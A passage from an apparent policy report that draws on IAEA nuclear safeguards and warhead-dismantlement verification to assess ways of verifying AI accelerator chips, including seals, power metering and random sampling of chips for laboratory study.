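and test whether measurement error could explain it. Suppose the operator declares 50 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors measure 49. The difference is 2%. If the two measurements together have a standard error of 0.5%, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The IAEA treats a significant difference as a sign of possible diversion that needs further investigation. A broken seal does not prove diversion either, and inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material again.

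Authentication at Rokkasho was expensive because most of the systems originally had few or no features for it. The inspectors dropped a plan to share the operator's system for measuring waste drums because they could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that each party should have its own instruments wherever possible, and that IAEA ownership might even have been cheaper.

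The IAEA still chose extensive joint use for J-MOX, a fuel factory under construction on the same site, apparently because limited space and money outweighed the case for full independence. According to *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, the agency, the Japanese government and the operator will each own and maintain some of the equipment. The IAEA must take part in every step from the first requirements to maintenance, but when the paper was written it was still working out how to split and authenticate the signals from one of the operator's systems.

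The IAEA also shares work with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Under a 1992 agreement, they use common instruments and often send one inspector to do a job that used to take two. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA's inspection effort in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to 1,200, partly because two large plants had closed. Euratom staff may install and remove sealed camera units without the IAEA, and a device on each unit confirms its location. However, the IAEA insisted on access to all the information it needed to reach its own conclusions. Treaty members could similarly share the work of checking chips, as long as each received the raw evidence.

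### Warhead verification

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have the added difficulty of confirming that an object is a real warhead without seeing the detailed measurements, which would reveal secrets of its design. The inspectors and the warhead's owner, called the host, therefore have to trust the same measuring device. The inspectors need to know that it will not pass a fake, and the host needs to know that it will not leak the secrets.

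From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an information barrier, equipment and procedures that keep the detailed measurements inside the measuring device. The device might check whether an object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It then shows only a green or red light for each check. Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Engineers have demonstrated prototypes, but inspectors have never used one to check a warhead under a treaty.

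After the device has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let the inspectors take it away, because its memory might contain secrets. The inspectors therefore have to examine it beforehand, but if the host then has it alone for even a night, they can no longer be sure that nobody has tampered with it. One solution is for the host to supply several identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the others away to dismantle.

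Suppose the host supplies ten devices and has rigged one. The inspectors have a 10% chance of choosing it for the measurement, in which case the tampering goes undetected. Otherwise, it is among the nine they dismantle in their laboratory. Rigging more than one is worse for the host, because the inspectors will always dismantle at least one. This assumes that the laboratory can recognise the change and that the host cannot influence the choice or alter the chosen device afterwards.

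Random selection does not help much if neither side can understand the device's electronics. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University described an information barrier based on the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. The chips also date from long before anyone planned to use them in warhead inspections, so they are very unlikely to contain a hidden function for that purpose. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its designers know that governments may want to use it to check compliance.

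### How the measures fit AI chips

A regulator could adapt most of the IAEA's measures, but some would work much better than others:

| IAEA measure | Closest equivalent for AI chips | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Design and software review | Experts study the code and layout of the root of trust | Good for open designs, poor for closed ones |
| Vulnerability assessment | A laboratory attacks chips that the regulator has bought | Good, if the laboratory assumes a hostile operator |
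| Calibration | The regulator runs a calculation of known size and checks the chip's activity report | Good for measuring activity, impossible for keys |
| Sealed enclosure | Inspectors seal the server | Practical for a few servers, difficult for thousands |
| Signature at the sensor | The chip signs its own measurements | Good, but the chipmaker created or certified the key |
| Separate data branch | The regulator takes readings directly from power meters | Good for activity, no use for firmware |
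| Unannounced comparison | Inspectors challenge chips in person and test their speed | Good for identity, weak for hidden functions |

Inspectors who doubt a pressure gauge can calibrate it against a known weight and correct it. Regulators can't check a chip's secret key this way, because the key has no correct value and no measurement of the chip can reveal whether the chipmaker kept a copy. They can only replace or supplement the key, if the chip allows it, as Caliptra does.

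Unlike most designers of confidential computing, the IAEA assumes that whoever houses the equipment may attack it physically. It does not accept data as independent evidence if a component critical to the instrument's security has been compromised. A regulator that adopted this rule would reject evidence from current processors vulnerable to TEE.fail, at least without further checks.

Seals would be hard to manage for so many machines. The million accelerators in the earlier enrolment example would need 125,000 seals, one per server, compared with the 120 or so systems at Rokkasho. With 50,000 replacements a year, inspectors would have to attend about 137 repairs a day. Operators could postpone repairs until a monthly visit, but they would lose the use of some expensive hardware while they waited.

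Outside measurements are more promising. An H100 can draw about 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 when idle. If a data centre reports that 1,000 of them are idle but the regulator's own meter shows them drawing 700 kilowatts, the report is almost certainly false. The regulator should follow the IAEA's practice and collect the operator's report before revealing the meter reading. Power use cannot show which firmware the chips are running, though, and an operator could blame other equipment on the same circuit.

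The experience at Rokkasho also suggests that a regulator should get involved early. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. This is even truer of a chip, because nobody can change its circuits or permanent code after manufacture. A regulator that wants an extra key or a signed activity meter has to ask for it during design, probably years before the first chip reaches a data centre.

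### Random selection of chips for laboratory study

A regulator could also take chips at random from data centres and compare their silicon with an approved design. The operator should not know in advance which chips the regulator will choose, and inspectors should seal them for transport. Operators may be less worried about exposing secrets than the owners of warheads are, since an accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but they would want to erase any permanent storage.

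Suppose 1% of the chips are altered. Each random pick then has a 99% chance of missing them, and *n* picks all miss with a probability of about 0.99*ⁿ*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the regulator needs

0.99*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or about 300 chips.

The IAEA uses a formula that takes account of the size of the group:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

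where *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of altered ones and *β* the accepted chance of missing them all. With 100 altered chips among 10,000, the answer is 296. With 10 among 1,000 it is 259, so sampling is cheap for a large fleet but would take about a quarter of a small operator's chips.

The IAEA does not start from a percentage. It first decides how much missing material would matter, and then works out how many items someone would have to falsify to divert that much. For chips, the answer depends on how many altered ones an operator would need for a serious violation. The last column below uses the earlier assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator:

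| Altered chips among a million | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Value of the chips in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | $9 million |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | $90 million |
| 100 | About 29,500 | $885 million |

The last row is hardly realistic if the laboratory has to destroy the chips. At one week per chip, a single microscope would need almost six years to examine even 300 chips, so the regulator would need about six microscopes to finish in a year. It would be cheaper to test many chips for unusual behaviour or power use and send only a random few, plus any suspicious ones, for destructive study.

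These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the sample for the 1% case doubles to about 600. Sampling is also less useful against a chipmaker that builds the same hidden function into every chip. A laboratory able to find the function would then need only one chip, and examining another 299 might not help a laboratory that missed it in the first.

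Random selection also gives the chip regulator less protection than it gives warhead inspectors. Warhead inspectors can dismantle nine devices out of ten because they need only one. A regulator has to leave nearly all the accelerators in service, so after finding one altered chip among 300, it might still have about 10,000 others to track down.
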